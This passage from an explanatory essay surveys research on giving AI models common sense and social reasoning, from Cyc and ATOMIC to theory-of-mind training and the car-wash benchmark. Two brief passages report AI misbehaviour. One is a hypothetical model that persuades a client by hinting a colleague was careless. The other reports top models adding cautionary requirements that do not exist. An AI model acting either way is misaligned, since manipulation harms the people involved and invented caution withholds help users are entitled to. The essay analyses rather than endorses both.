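| TactfulToM (white lies) | 45.8 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 50.8 |
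| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 74.5 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 77.5 |

After training on only 700 questions, the 8B model averaged about 73% across the eight tests, ahead of GPT-5 at 70% and just behind o3 at 74%. Some of the gains carried over to tests from outside the training set, especially SimpleToM. Before training, the model got 94% of SimpleToM's questions about knowledge right but only 34% of those about whether behaviour was reasonable. Training raised the second score to 99%. Song and colleagues blame failures of theory of mind partly on architecture and the lack of a body, but neither can have been the obstacle here, because the score rose without a change in architecture or the addition of a body.

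Other gains were small or questionable. Part of the 8B model's gain on MotiveBench only made up for what it had lost by reasoning step by step, since the untrained model scored 79% with that reasoning switched off. Scores on white lies, the closest of these tests to telling a client that a report is late "due to unforeseen circumstances", rose by only about four points. Scores hardly changed on Social IQa, a 2019 test that includes questions such as why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret (so that nobody else would hear). Every test in the table is multiple choice, so the results can't show whether the trained models would write a better email to the client.

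Rewarding the reasoning also mattered less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, the 8B model still averaged 70% and made about four-fifths of the total gain, while the 4B model made about half. The reasoning rewards helped more on ToMBench-Hard, where the 8B model scored 50% without them and 63% with them. In a human audit of 80 cases, removing the reward for correct steps cut the share of correct interpretations from 77.5% to 71.3%, a difference of only five cases.

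### Learning from games

ToMBench-Hard needed people to write the questions and agree on the answers, but games don't, because their rules decide who wins. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on three games as well as on mathematics, and they compare learning from games to the informal learning that people do outside school. The first was matrix games, in which two players each choose a move from a table of payoffs, and the best choice depends on what the other player will do. The second was noughts and crosses. The third and most social was Who's the Spy, in which one player's secret word differs from everyone else's. The players describe their words over two rounds, then vote on who the spy is. A good description shows the others that you have their word without revealing it to the spy.

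Training on all the games at once worked badly. The games differ in length and in how often they give a reward, and when each update mixed them, learning one game interfered with learning another. Lyu and colleagues instead updated the model on one game at a time, cycling through the games. They argue mathematically that this favours changes that help with several games at once. On four general tests, a 7-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for mixed training and 53.4% for no extra training.

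The paper's main comparison is with a model trained only on mathematics, whose score it gives as 42.0%. But the four scores it lists for that model average 52.5%, so the actual advantage is about five points rather than fifteen.

Training raised the model's win rate at Who's the Spy against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 25% to 42%, but barely improved its answers to questions about people. Its Social IQa score went from 75.4% to 75.6%, and training on Who's the Spy alone lowered it slightly. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, improved from 28% to 67%, but probably only because it learned to answer in the expected form. Its original score was below the 33% that guessing among three options would give, and training on mathematics alone raised it to 66%.

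Social IQa may be the wrong test of what models learn from the games, since it rewards knowing what people usually do and the games reward outwitting an opponent. But the games leave out much of what makes social life difficult. For example, a player who deceives the others in one round of Who's the Spy faces no consequences for it in the next.

### Practising on simulated people

Role-play can come closer to real work. To train a model to break the news about the late market study, a developer could have another model play the client, who has a board meeting on the 14th and remembers the last missed deadline. The model in training writes the email, the simulated client replies, and at the end the client renews the contract or doesn't. The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* explains that developers want simulated users because a model that works with people has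 to learn how a customer would react to a particular message, or which explanation would clear up a student's misunderstanding, and it can't easily learn that on its own.

Simulated clients can also provide the results of options nobody chose, which real correspondence never records. A developer can restart a simulated client from the same point and try a phone call, an email and a long silence fifty times each. This is a controlled comparison, but it only shows which approach works best on the simulated client.

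Simulated people may behave too sensibly. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study by Binz and colleagues, who collected about 26 million responses from some 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well different models predicted them. Models that had only been pretrained did better than the assistants developers had made from them, and reasoning models did worst. The pretrained models are improving with each generation, but the gap between them and the assistants is growing. The assistants also did worse when the researchers counted only correct predictions, so the gap isn't just a result of assistants giving less varied answers than a crowd of people would. A developer who uses an assistant to play the client is therefore likely to get an unusually patient one, and a model that practises on it may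 learn that clients forgive anything if the explanation is clear.

Better simulations seem possible with enough information about each person. The company Simile builds simulated people from long interviews, purchase records and other data. Its founder, Joon Sung Park, told the podcast Latent Space that his simulated people matched real people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. For instance, if someone gives the same answers 80% of the time, the simulation would be right 68% of the time. This is the founder's own account, and predicting survey answers is easier than predicting how an annoyed client will behave over six months.

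This kind of information is scarce. *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* points out that public collections of chatbot conversations contain only one or a few conversations per person, too little to capture anyone's less typical habits. Companies whose customers return repeatedly with real tasks are best placed to build better collections, so simulation again raises the problem of who holds the private records.

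Still, a model could learn something from practising on imperfect simulations. The SimpleToM results suggest that models fail to apply some of what they have learned about people, and rehearsal can fix that without any new information. For example, a model might already be able to infer that a client who has to face her board needs a firm date, and after enough role-play it would offer one without being asked. But it wouldn't learn anything about clients that wasn't already in either it or the model playing the client, and it might pick up tricks that only work on the simulated client. Testing the trained model on real people it hasn't practised with would show whether it had.

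### From one conversation to lasting relationships

The startup humans& is betting that models need more demanding training. Its founders include Andi Peng, who worked at Anthropic, and Eric Zelikman, who worked at xAI. By January 2026, three months after it launched, it had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion, according to Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*. Peng complained that Anthropic trains its models to work alone for hours, whereas she thinks of machines and people as complementary. The company wants a new kind of model designed for social intelligence, according to Liberal.gr's *Humans&*, which draws on the founders' interview with TechCrunch. The model is supposed to ask useful questions, remember earlier discussions, understand people's motives and relationships, and help groups reach decisions.

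The company plans to combine long-horizon and multi-agent reinforcement learning. In long-horizon training, the reward comes only after a long series of actions. A model might exchange two hundred messages over a simulated project and get a single score at the end, which makes it hard to tell which messages helped. In multi-agent training, several models act in the same setting, and each one's behaviour changes the situation for the others. If one model makes a promise to the client, another may have to do extra work to keep it.

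According to Song and colleagues, ordinary models struggle in such settings because they rely too much on the latest messages and lose track of the overall plan, misread what the other agents are doing, and have trouble telling when a task is finished. Adding an agent to check the others' work reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. So humans& is trying to fix a real weakness, but the money it has raised from investors isn't evidence that its training will work.

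Strong results in persuasion would show that models have some useful social knowledge. A model that can change someone's mind must be getting something right about that person, even if it works mainly by producing relevant facts faster than a human could. But the weakness could still be serious, because success at persuasion doesn't show that a model can look after relationships among several people.

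Researchers usually measure persuasion in one person, soon after one conversation, by whether that person changed their opinion or handed over money. Suppose a model persuades the client to accept the 30th by hinting that the colleague has been careless. That would count as a success, even if the colleague finds out, the manager is left with two people who won't work together, and the client is less willing to believe the next explanation. A consultant who expects to deal with all three next year might accept an angrier client today. Sometimes it is better to let the client win the argument, but training a model only to persuade wouldn't teach it that. To test whether a model can manage these relationships, researchers would have to ask the client, the colleague and the manager about their working relationships, and ask again after the next late report.

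## Giving machines common sense: rules, crowds and large text corpora

A model needs a good deal of common sense to learn from stories about people. To work out where Mike will look for his hammer, it has to know that people can see through glass, which stories rarely explain. Researchers have been trying to give computers this kind of knowledge since the 1950s. They first wrote it down as logic and later asked the public to contribute it. Today's models get most of it from ordinary text, even though such text rarely states it outright.

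### Logic and the frame problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. The paper, published in 1959, proposed a program called the advice taker. Programmers at the time gave computers step-by-step orders. The advice taker would also accept statements of fact, which McCarthy and Minsky called "declarative" sentences in an MIT progress report. In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program is told, among other facts, that the desk and the car are both at home and that one can drive anywhere in the county. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive. For McCarthy, a program had common sense if it could draw the obvious conclusions from what it had been told.

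Telling a program what doesn't happen turned out to be harder. Suppose it has two rules, that painting a block blue makes it blue and that moving a block to the garden puts it in the garden. It paints a red block blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would know that the block in the garden is blue, but the program can conclude only that a block is there, because it has no rule that moving a block leaves its colour unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. McCarthy's abstract *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) describes it as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs".

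One can add a rule for each property that an action doesn't change, but most actions leave most properties unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties therefore require almost M × N extra rules. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 rules.

A much shorter option is a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under this rule, the program has to withdraw its conclusion about the block's colour if someone moves the block into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic can't express such a rule because new facts never cancel old conclusions, so researchers invented logics that allow withdrawal. These had problems of their own. In a famous example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. The program should conclude that he dies, but a rule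 to assume as few changes as possible also permits a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Logicians eventually found workable solutions, and the encyclopedia calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Philosophers saw a wider problem in how a program could tell which of its facts an event affects. Postponing the market study doesn't change the client's address, but it makes the study useless for her board meeting. A program with fifty facts can check them all, but one with a hundred million needs a way to find the relevant ones, and which are relevant depends on the situation. Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules for recognising the situation would need further rules, without end. Others replied that people overlook consequences too, so a program needn't be perfect. That lowers the standard, but it doesn't explain how people realise that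 the delay affects the board meeting.

### Cyc

In 1984, Doug Lenat began the largest attempt to write down common sense. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives his reasons and uses the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the police, or the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Researchers later built a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, from pairs like this. Lenat argued that a computer couldn't learn from text without common sense, and that it couldn't get common sense without learning. He planned to have people enter about a million facts by hand, after which he expected the machine to know enough to start reading for itself.

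The facts were ones that no encyclopedia would print. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. You have to be awake to eat. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, the rule about eating looks like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?EVENT Eating)
       (doneBy ?EVENT ?PERSON))
  (awakeDuring ?PERSON ?EVENT))
```

In other words, if a person is eating, that person is awake. But sleepwalkers sometimes eat, so the rule needs an exception. A patient may also be asleep while being fed through a tube. If that counts as eating, the rule needs another exception, and if it doesn't, someone has to write a definition of eating that excludes feeding tubes but includes food taken through a straw.

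Exceptions also combine. Lenat's rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts fails during heart surgery, in the dark, or when someone wears a mask or turns away. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Lenat's team avoided listing them all by treating each rule as true by default and filing it under a context with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and everyone can see. The team had first given each rule a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead compared arguments for and against a conclusion. Defaults and contexts saved a great deal of writing, but somebody still had to think of every exception that mattered, and the program still had to pick the right context.

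By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years entering about a million facts and rules, which covered some 100,000 concepts. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came, though Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending. That is nearly $7 per assertion. The pace of work also suggests that the plan failed. The team entered the first million assertions at about 10,000 per person-year and the next 29 million at about 15,000. The rate should have risen far more if Cyc had started learning by reading. The comparison is rough, since Lenat considered the number of assertions a misleading measure. One general rule that people in one profession are rarely in another can replace "surgeons are rarely masons" and a million similar assertions.

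MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use after 31 years. Its known applications were mostly conventional, such as combining databases. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), from the US defence research agency DARPA, explains that Cyc's concepts had sharp boundaries that never quite fitted what people meant, and that questions in ordinary English never quite matched the concepts. Each new use therefore needed more work by hand. This explains Cyc's limited success better than the fact that it was a closed system, which *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests may have led researchers elsewhere to ignore it. Lenat's own staff had full access and still couldn't get Cyc to learn by reading.

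### Volunteers, paid workers and COMET

Open Mind Common Sense, which began at MIT in 1999, used volunteers instead of logicians. Anyone on the web could type in an everyday fact in plain English. By 2016 more than 15,000 people had contributed over a million English facts. That was about as many as Cyc had in 1995, and collecting them cost far less. Researchers used these facts to build ConceptNet, a network of short phrases joined by labelled links, such as a "used for" link from "bicycle" to "riding".

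The links were easy to collect because they left out the contexts that had taken Lenat's team so long. A link from "apologise" to "be forgiven" doesn't show that someone who apologises for a third missed deadline may not be forgiven. Programs that gathered facts from the web had the same weakness. NELL, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, had been processing web pages continuously since 2010 and had collected 120 million beliefs by the time Gunning wrote. One was that the Maple Leafs, Toronto's ice hockey team, had won the Stanley Cup, with no date to show that their last win was in 1967.

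In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues published ATOMIC, a collection of about 877,000 if-then statements about social common sense. They paid crowdworkers to write what would probably come before and after everyday events. The statements were of nine types, including what a person intended, what they needed to do first and how others would react. For instance, if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment. These statements are useful, but they don't cover events that nobody entered. The crowdworkers might have covered missing a deadline, but probably not telling a client that a study will arrive sixteen days after her board meeting.

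COMET, also from 2019, was meant to fill such gaps. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues took GPT, an early language model already trained on a large collection of books, and trained it further on ATOMIC and ConceptNet. Given the first part of a statement and the type of link, the model learned to write the rest. It could then do the same for events that weren't in either dataset. Human raters accepted 77.5% of its first answers for ATOMIC and 91.7% for ConceptNet. A 77.5% success rate is good for a single guess but not for a chain of them, because if the errors are independent, three guesses in a row are all right only about 47% of the time (0.775³).

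COMET did worse without pretraining on books, so some of its common sense came from ordinary text rather than from crowdworkers. Two years later, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3 write about 6.5 million statements in the style of ATOMIC. After a second model filtered out the bad ones, the collection was larger, more varied and more accurate than the human-written one. Crowdworkers were still useful for supplying examples and judging which statements were good.

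### DARPA's programme

Gunning's paper explained the thinking behind DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, which aimed to build a general service that other AI systems could consult, for example to check whether a planned action was reasonable. He proposed two ways to build it. One system would learn from experience, as a child does, and match what 18-month-olds understand about objects, people and places. Researchers would show it videos of, say, one solid object passing through another, and check whether it registered surprise where babies do. Another system would read the web "like a research librarian" and answer questions about everyday life as well as an average adult.

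The programme funded some of the later work on ATOMIC, but neither approach seems to have produced the general service that Gunning described. Developers of large language models reached much of the librarian's goal without setting out to build a store of common sense. The planned exams included questions about physical and social situations, and GPT-4 later cleared the threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues set on PIQA, a test of reasoning about physical situations. Gunning had thought that progress would depend on concepts grounded in sight and movement. The success of models trained mostly on text counts against this, at least for questions that people can put into words. That success is much weaker evidence about the infant exams, which used videos and simulated rooms.

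### How predicting words produces common sense

Lenat described his work as automating the "white space" in documents, meaning the knowledge that writers assume their readers already have. Pretraining can recover some of this knowledge from the text, because writers' word choices depend on facts they leave unstated.

In the sentence "The board met on the 14th and the study arrived on the 30th, so the directors had to decide without it," a model that ignores the dates might give "without" a probability of 0.02. A model that has learned that a document can't inform a meeting that is already over might give it 0.6. The training penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the penalty falls from about 3.9 to 0.5. The same knowledge helps with sentences about late witnesses, missed trains and flowers that arrive after a funeral. Learning this therefore lowers the penalty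 on thousands of sentences, including ones the model hasn't seen, which memorising a single sentence can't do.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models absorb many commonsense truths in this way but deny that models reason with them. They say a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training data. This is plausible for a famous question, but nobody has written about this particular client and study, so the model has no common continuation to repeat and must generalise from other sentences. Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine that such new combinations of familiar material are trivial for language models. Floridi and colleagues give a philosophical argument with examples rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that some researchers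 think models form an implicit picture of the world.

Word prediction also makes models favour the usual answer when the case is unusual. Suppose that passages of a certain kind end in the usual way 99 times out of 100, and that a small detail signals the exception. A model that ignores the detail and always gives the usual ending a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of

0.99 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.01 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056

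A model that reads the detail perfectly has no penalty, so learning to notice it lowers the penalty by only 0.056 per passage. If the two endings were equally common, the penalty for ignoring the detail would be about 0.69 per passage, roughly twelve times as much. Training therefore tends to teach the usual ending long before the exception. Until the model learns the exception, it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 in the cases where the detail matters.

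This probably helps to explain why ChatGPT multiplied the drying time of Choi's laundry, and why some chatbots advised people to walk to a nearby car wash. Models can still learn exceptions. Once a larger model that trains for longer has made the easy gains, rarer details become worth learning, and post-training can reward a model for noticing them. But an answer based on the usual case can look sensible even when the case is an exception. For the late study, a model may suggest an apology and a firm new date, which is good advice for most clients, but a client with a board meeting on the 14th might prefer to have the finished half now.

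### Synthetic common sense

Developers can also have one model write everyday situations for another to learn from. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026) did this for a task in which a model gets three to five words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street", and must write a plausible sentence using them all. The existing training set, CommonGen, has about 67,000 human-written sentences, but usually only one for each set of words.

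The researchers built their own dataset, CommonSyn, by taking two words from a CommonGen word set and asking a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, to add one to three more. The same model then wrote twelve sentences for each new word set, using three different prompts. A Google model scored the sentences for plausibility, and the researchers discarded those below 4 out of 10. From the rest, they chose 83,184 that were both plausible and different from one another.

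They trained eleven smaller models on the result. The table gives the percentage scores for one, Llama-3.1-8B. The first row's score is the share of outputs that contain all the words, multiplied by the share that GPT-4o judged at least as good as a human's sentence. The next three rows use only GPT-4o's comparison, and the last gives accuracy.

| Task | Before training | After CommonGen (human-written) | After CommonSyn (synthetic) |
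|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a sentence from given words | 16.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 |
| Explaining why a statement is absurd | 75.3 | 41.7 | 78.9 |
| Suggesting what explains an event | 54.6 | 25.9 | 61.1 |
| Ending a story | 87.2 | 43.0 | 88.6 |
| Answering commonsense questions (average of three tests) | 63.8 | 60.1 | 63.7 |

The synthetic data clearly beat the human-written data. Training on the human-written CommonGen made the model worse at everything except the task that data was for, and the model wrote about "shooting a watermelon with a water pistol on a dog". But CommonSyn, the synthetic data, probably didn't teach the model many new facts about the world. The original model scored badly on the first task partly because it was long-winded and left out some of the required words, and GPT-4o had instructions to prefer concise sentences. Much of the large gain may therefore have come from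 learning to write short sentences that used every required word. The average score on commonsense questions, which depends less on style, didn't improve.

CommonSyn might still pass some common sense from a large model to a small one. But as with simulated clients, the data can't contain much that the models behind it lack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### The case for writing knowledge down again

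A trained model's common sense is spread over billions of weights, so nobody can look up one fact and correct it. This is one reason some researchers still want explicit knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc. People would check the system's facts and rules of thumb, and a separate program would deduce what followed from them. A user could then see every step of the argument and where each fact came from. Marcus defended the aim again after Lenat's death, in *Doug Lenat 1950-2023*. He doesn't expect anyone to swap a language model for Cyc, but thinks that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done".

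Language models could remove one of Cyc's main obstacles by translating ordinary questions into formal ones, but errors in the translation would carry over into the proof. If the model leaves out the board meeting on the 14th, the reasoning program will reason correctly from an incomplete description of the client's situation. A database also supplies facts, while recent failures, such as GPT-5's with the sour milk, often involve facts that the model already has. Adding "people don't act on what they don't know" to the database wouldn't help unless the model looked it up.

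Cyc was also proprietary, so other researchers couldn't easily check it or build on it. In February 2026, the computer scientist Vinay Chaudhri argued for a public store of codified knowledge, which would avoid that problem and let many organisations share the cost and correct one another's mistakes. But ConceptNet was always public, and openness alone wouldn't reduce the number of exceptions.

Olympiad mathematics is perhaps the best example for supporters of codified knowledge. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step of a proof, and it could draw on definitions and theorems that mathematicians had already written in Lean. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard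 with proofs in ordinary English. Formal proofs may have helped in training, since the companies haven't published the full details, but the models didn't need to consult a formal library during the competition.

AlphaProof's approach would be hard to apply to common sense. The proof checker Lean was useful in training largely because it could reject wrong proofs automatically, which let the model learn from millions of attempts. A database of everyday knowledge can't reject wrong conclusions this way, because its rules have exceptions and a conclusion that breaks one may still be right.

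Codified knowledge is more promising where people have already agreed on the rules. For the late study, a knowledge store could hold the delivery date in the contract, the penalty for missing it and the notice the consultancy must give. A program could then reliably work out what the consultancy owes. Whether the client will insist on the penalty depends on things that aren't in the contract, such as how much she likes the people she has been working with.

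## Testing for common sense

A test of common sense needs questions that nearly everyone can answer, but a program without common sense may find another way to answer them. Researchers learned this from a test that had seemed very hard to cheat.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It consists of paired sentences like these:

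- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The program has to say what "it" refers to. Readers know at once that the trophy is too big or the suitcase too small, usually without noticing that "it" could refer to either. The designers named the test the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair of sentences in 1972. Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is a variant of Winograd's.

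The designers thought this would work better than the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation and can get a long way with jokes and changes of subject. A Winograd question has a right answer. Grammar doesn't help, because both readings are grammatical. Counting which words tend to appear together shouldn't help much either, since the two sentences differ by one word, and that word suits a trophy about as well as a suitcase. Guessing gets 50% right. Doing much better seemed to require knowing that things don't fit inside smaller things.

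In a 2016 competition, the best program scored 58%. By 2019, several scored above 90%. Researchers had taken models pretrained on ordinary text and trained them further on problems like those in the test. Many of these problems came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 written by crowdworkers. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues concluded that programs had beaten the test without acquiring general common sense.

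It was reasonable to conclude that passing this test doesn't show common sense, though a sceptic who says the same of every test a model passes will never have to admit being wrong. The test was supposed to be impossible to pass without common sense, but a model that has practised on thousands of pronoun puzzles may just have become good at that kind of puzzle. A better check would use a question that doesn't look like any familiar kind of puzzle.

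### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, then asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four said he should walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question requires no special knowledge and only one step of reasoning, but like Yejin Choi's laundry question, it doesn't state the fact that determines the answer.

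Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published a larger test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes how Opper made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose to drive. When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. The online discussion was too recent to have reached any model's training data.

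Even ten out of ten leaves some doubt, because a model that fails a quarter of the time would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving at first, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten repeat runs, it made much the same argument but chose walking every time.

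Opper has a commercial interest in these results, since its report recommends the company's tools for giving models more context. But the company published the data from every run, and other researchers have found the same mistake.

The human comparison is weaker. Opper had the data company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. Wunderlich describes the participants as having "two buttons and no time to think", and reports no check on whether they had read the question. If everyone who read it chose to drive and the rest pressed a button at random, 57% of participants would have had to press at random to produce this result (0.43 + 0.57/2 = 0.715). Some people surely did read the question and get it wrong, but the survey can't show how many, so it doesn't establish that nearly three in ten people lack common sense, or that GPT-5 has as much as the average person.

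### Varying the distance

A wrong answer doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at seven models whose weights are public, which let them read the probability that each model gave to each answer. They asked about a car wash 100 metres away, added "Final:" to get an immediate verdict, and calculated a score:

score = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

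This is the log-odds of walking over driving. A score of zero means the model is undecided, and a positive score means it favours walking. If we ignore every other word the model might produce, the score converts to a probability:

p(walk) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Qwen3.5-27B scored an average of +2.2 over six wordings, which gives walking a probability of 90%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged −2.4, which gives walking 8% and driving 92%. The other five models all favoured walking, the most extreme by odds of about a million to one.

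GPT-OSS-120B seems to have understood the question. To check this, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk a short distance and drive a long one. A model that decides based on the purpose of the trip should favour driving to the car wash at any distance, so its score should stay below zero. The table gives the results for four of the models.

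| Model | Score for car wash at 10 m | Score for coffee at 10 m | Favours driving to car wash from | Favours driving to coffee from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

In all seven models, the car wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores (the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.97), but they were lower by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. So the purpose of the trip made the models more inclined to recommend driving, but only as one factor weighed against distance. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right largely because it had a general bias against walking. It gave walking only a 71% chance even for coffee ten metres away.

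A score that changes with distance isn't always a problem. If a model gave driving a probability of 99% at 10 metres and 99.9% at 10 kilometres, its advice would be right at both. When Li and colleagues asked models about carrying home a heavy purchase, the scores also varied with distance, but four of the six models chose correctly at every distance because the item's weight had a large enough effect on the scores.

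The method also requires an answer before the model has written any reasoning, and reasoning might remind it of the car. But reasoning doesn't always help. In Opper's test, which required a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten tries. The same model looks reliable in the other set-up, although the questions are almost the same.

### When walking is the right answer

A model can answer "drive" without taking into account that the car is needed, so a tester should also ask a version where it isn't. For example, someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. A model that answers "drive" in both cases is ignoring the purpose of the trip, but it would get full marks on a test with only the original question.

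Li and colleagues built the CORE-100 benchmark from 100 such pairs. In each, a small edit removes a hidden requirement and reverses the choice that people prefer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" means there is no longer something heavy to carry. In July 2026 they tested ten models on each version seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the cautious option, such as driving, when it was needed and when it wasn't. The last column is the difference between those two rates, so a model that ignores the requirement scores zero.

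| | Cautious when needed (%) | Cautious when not needed (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, which would put it first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth of the ten on the pairs. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the human raters. The human score is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed. Still, these raters were trained and paid $35 an hour, and they did much better, which suggests that carelessness is a good part of why Opper's figure was only 71.5%.

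Models missed requirements mostly when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at a car wash. On those questions GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Publicity about the original question could have helped newer models, but it can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 got that question right ten times out of ten in the week it appeared.

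By mid-2026, the best models had largely stopped overlooking the car, and their more common mistake was adding a requirement that didn't exist. With the late market study, such a model might correctly warn that the 30th is too late for a board meeting on the 14th, then give the same warning when the board doesn't meet until the following month.

Developers often have one model mark another's answers, and the marker can make this mistake too if it is told what a question was originally meant to test. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the hidden requirement from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the response.

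### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that says "walk" almost certainly knows that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it was wrong every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but a model without that knowledge couldn't have used it.

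Jo then tried putting different instructions before the question. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Supplying facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced 6 correct answers out of 20. Asking the model to set out the situation, task, action and result produced 17, and combining all of these with some further background produced 20. Changing only the prompt had raised the model's score from 0% to 100%. The "task" step seems to have mattered most. In all 17 successes with the four-step instructions, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there.

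The improvement mostly disappeared in a longer prompt. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 100 out of 100 with the four-step instructions. When Jo put them inside the much longer prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product Jo develops, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics, which probably made the model answer before reasoning. In one case it wrote "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there.

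Both experiments used a single question, and the correct answer was always "drive", so the instructions may have just made the model more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, using their pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved results, by about four percentage points. Another instruction, to imagine that the key object or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 needlessly choose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often.

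In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) also tried to distinguish knowledge that models lack from knowledge they have but don't use. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to each that could lead a model to start calculating. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, properly objected to 54.8% of the requests. GPT-5.5 objected to 45.5% and the weakest model to 8.8%. The researchers chose and rewrote questions to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

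Models often noticed the problem and did the calculation anyway. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models answered over 90% correctly. This is good evidence that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it, though only in cases where they had noticed something wrong. The researchers didn't ask these follow-up questions for cases where the models had shown no sign of noticing, and some of those could reflect real ignorance.

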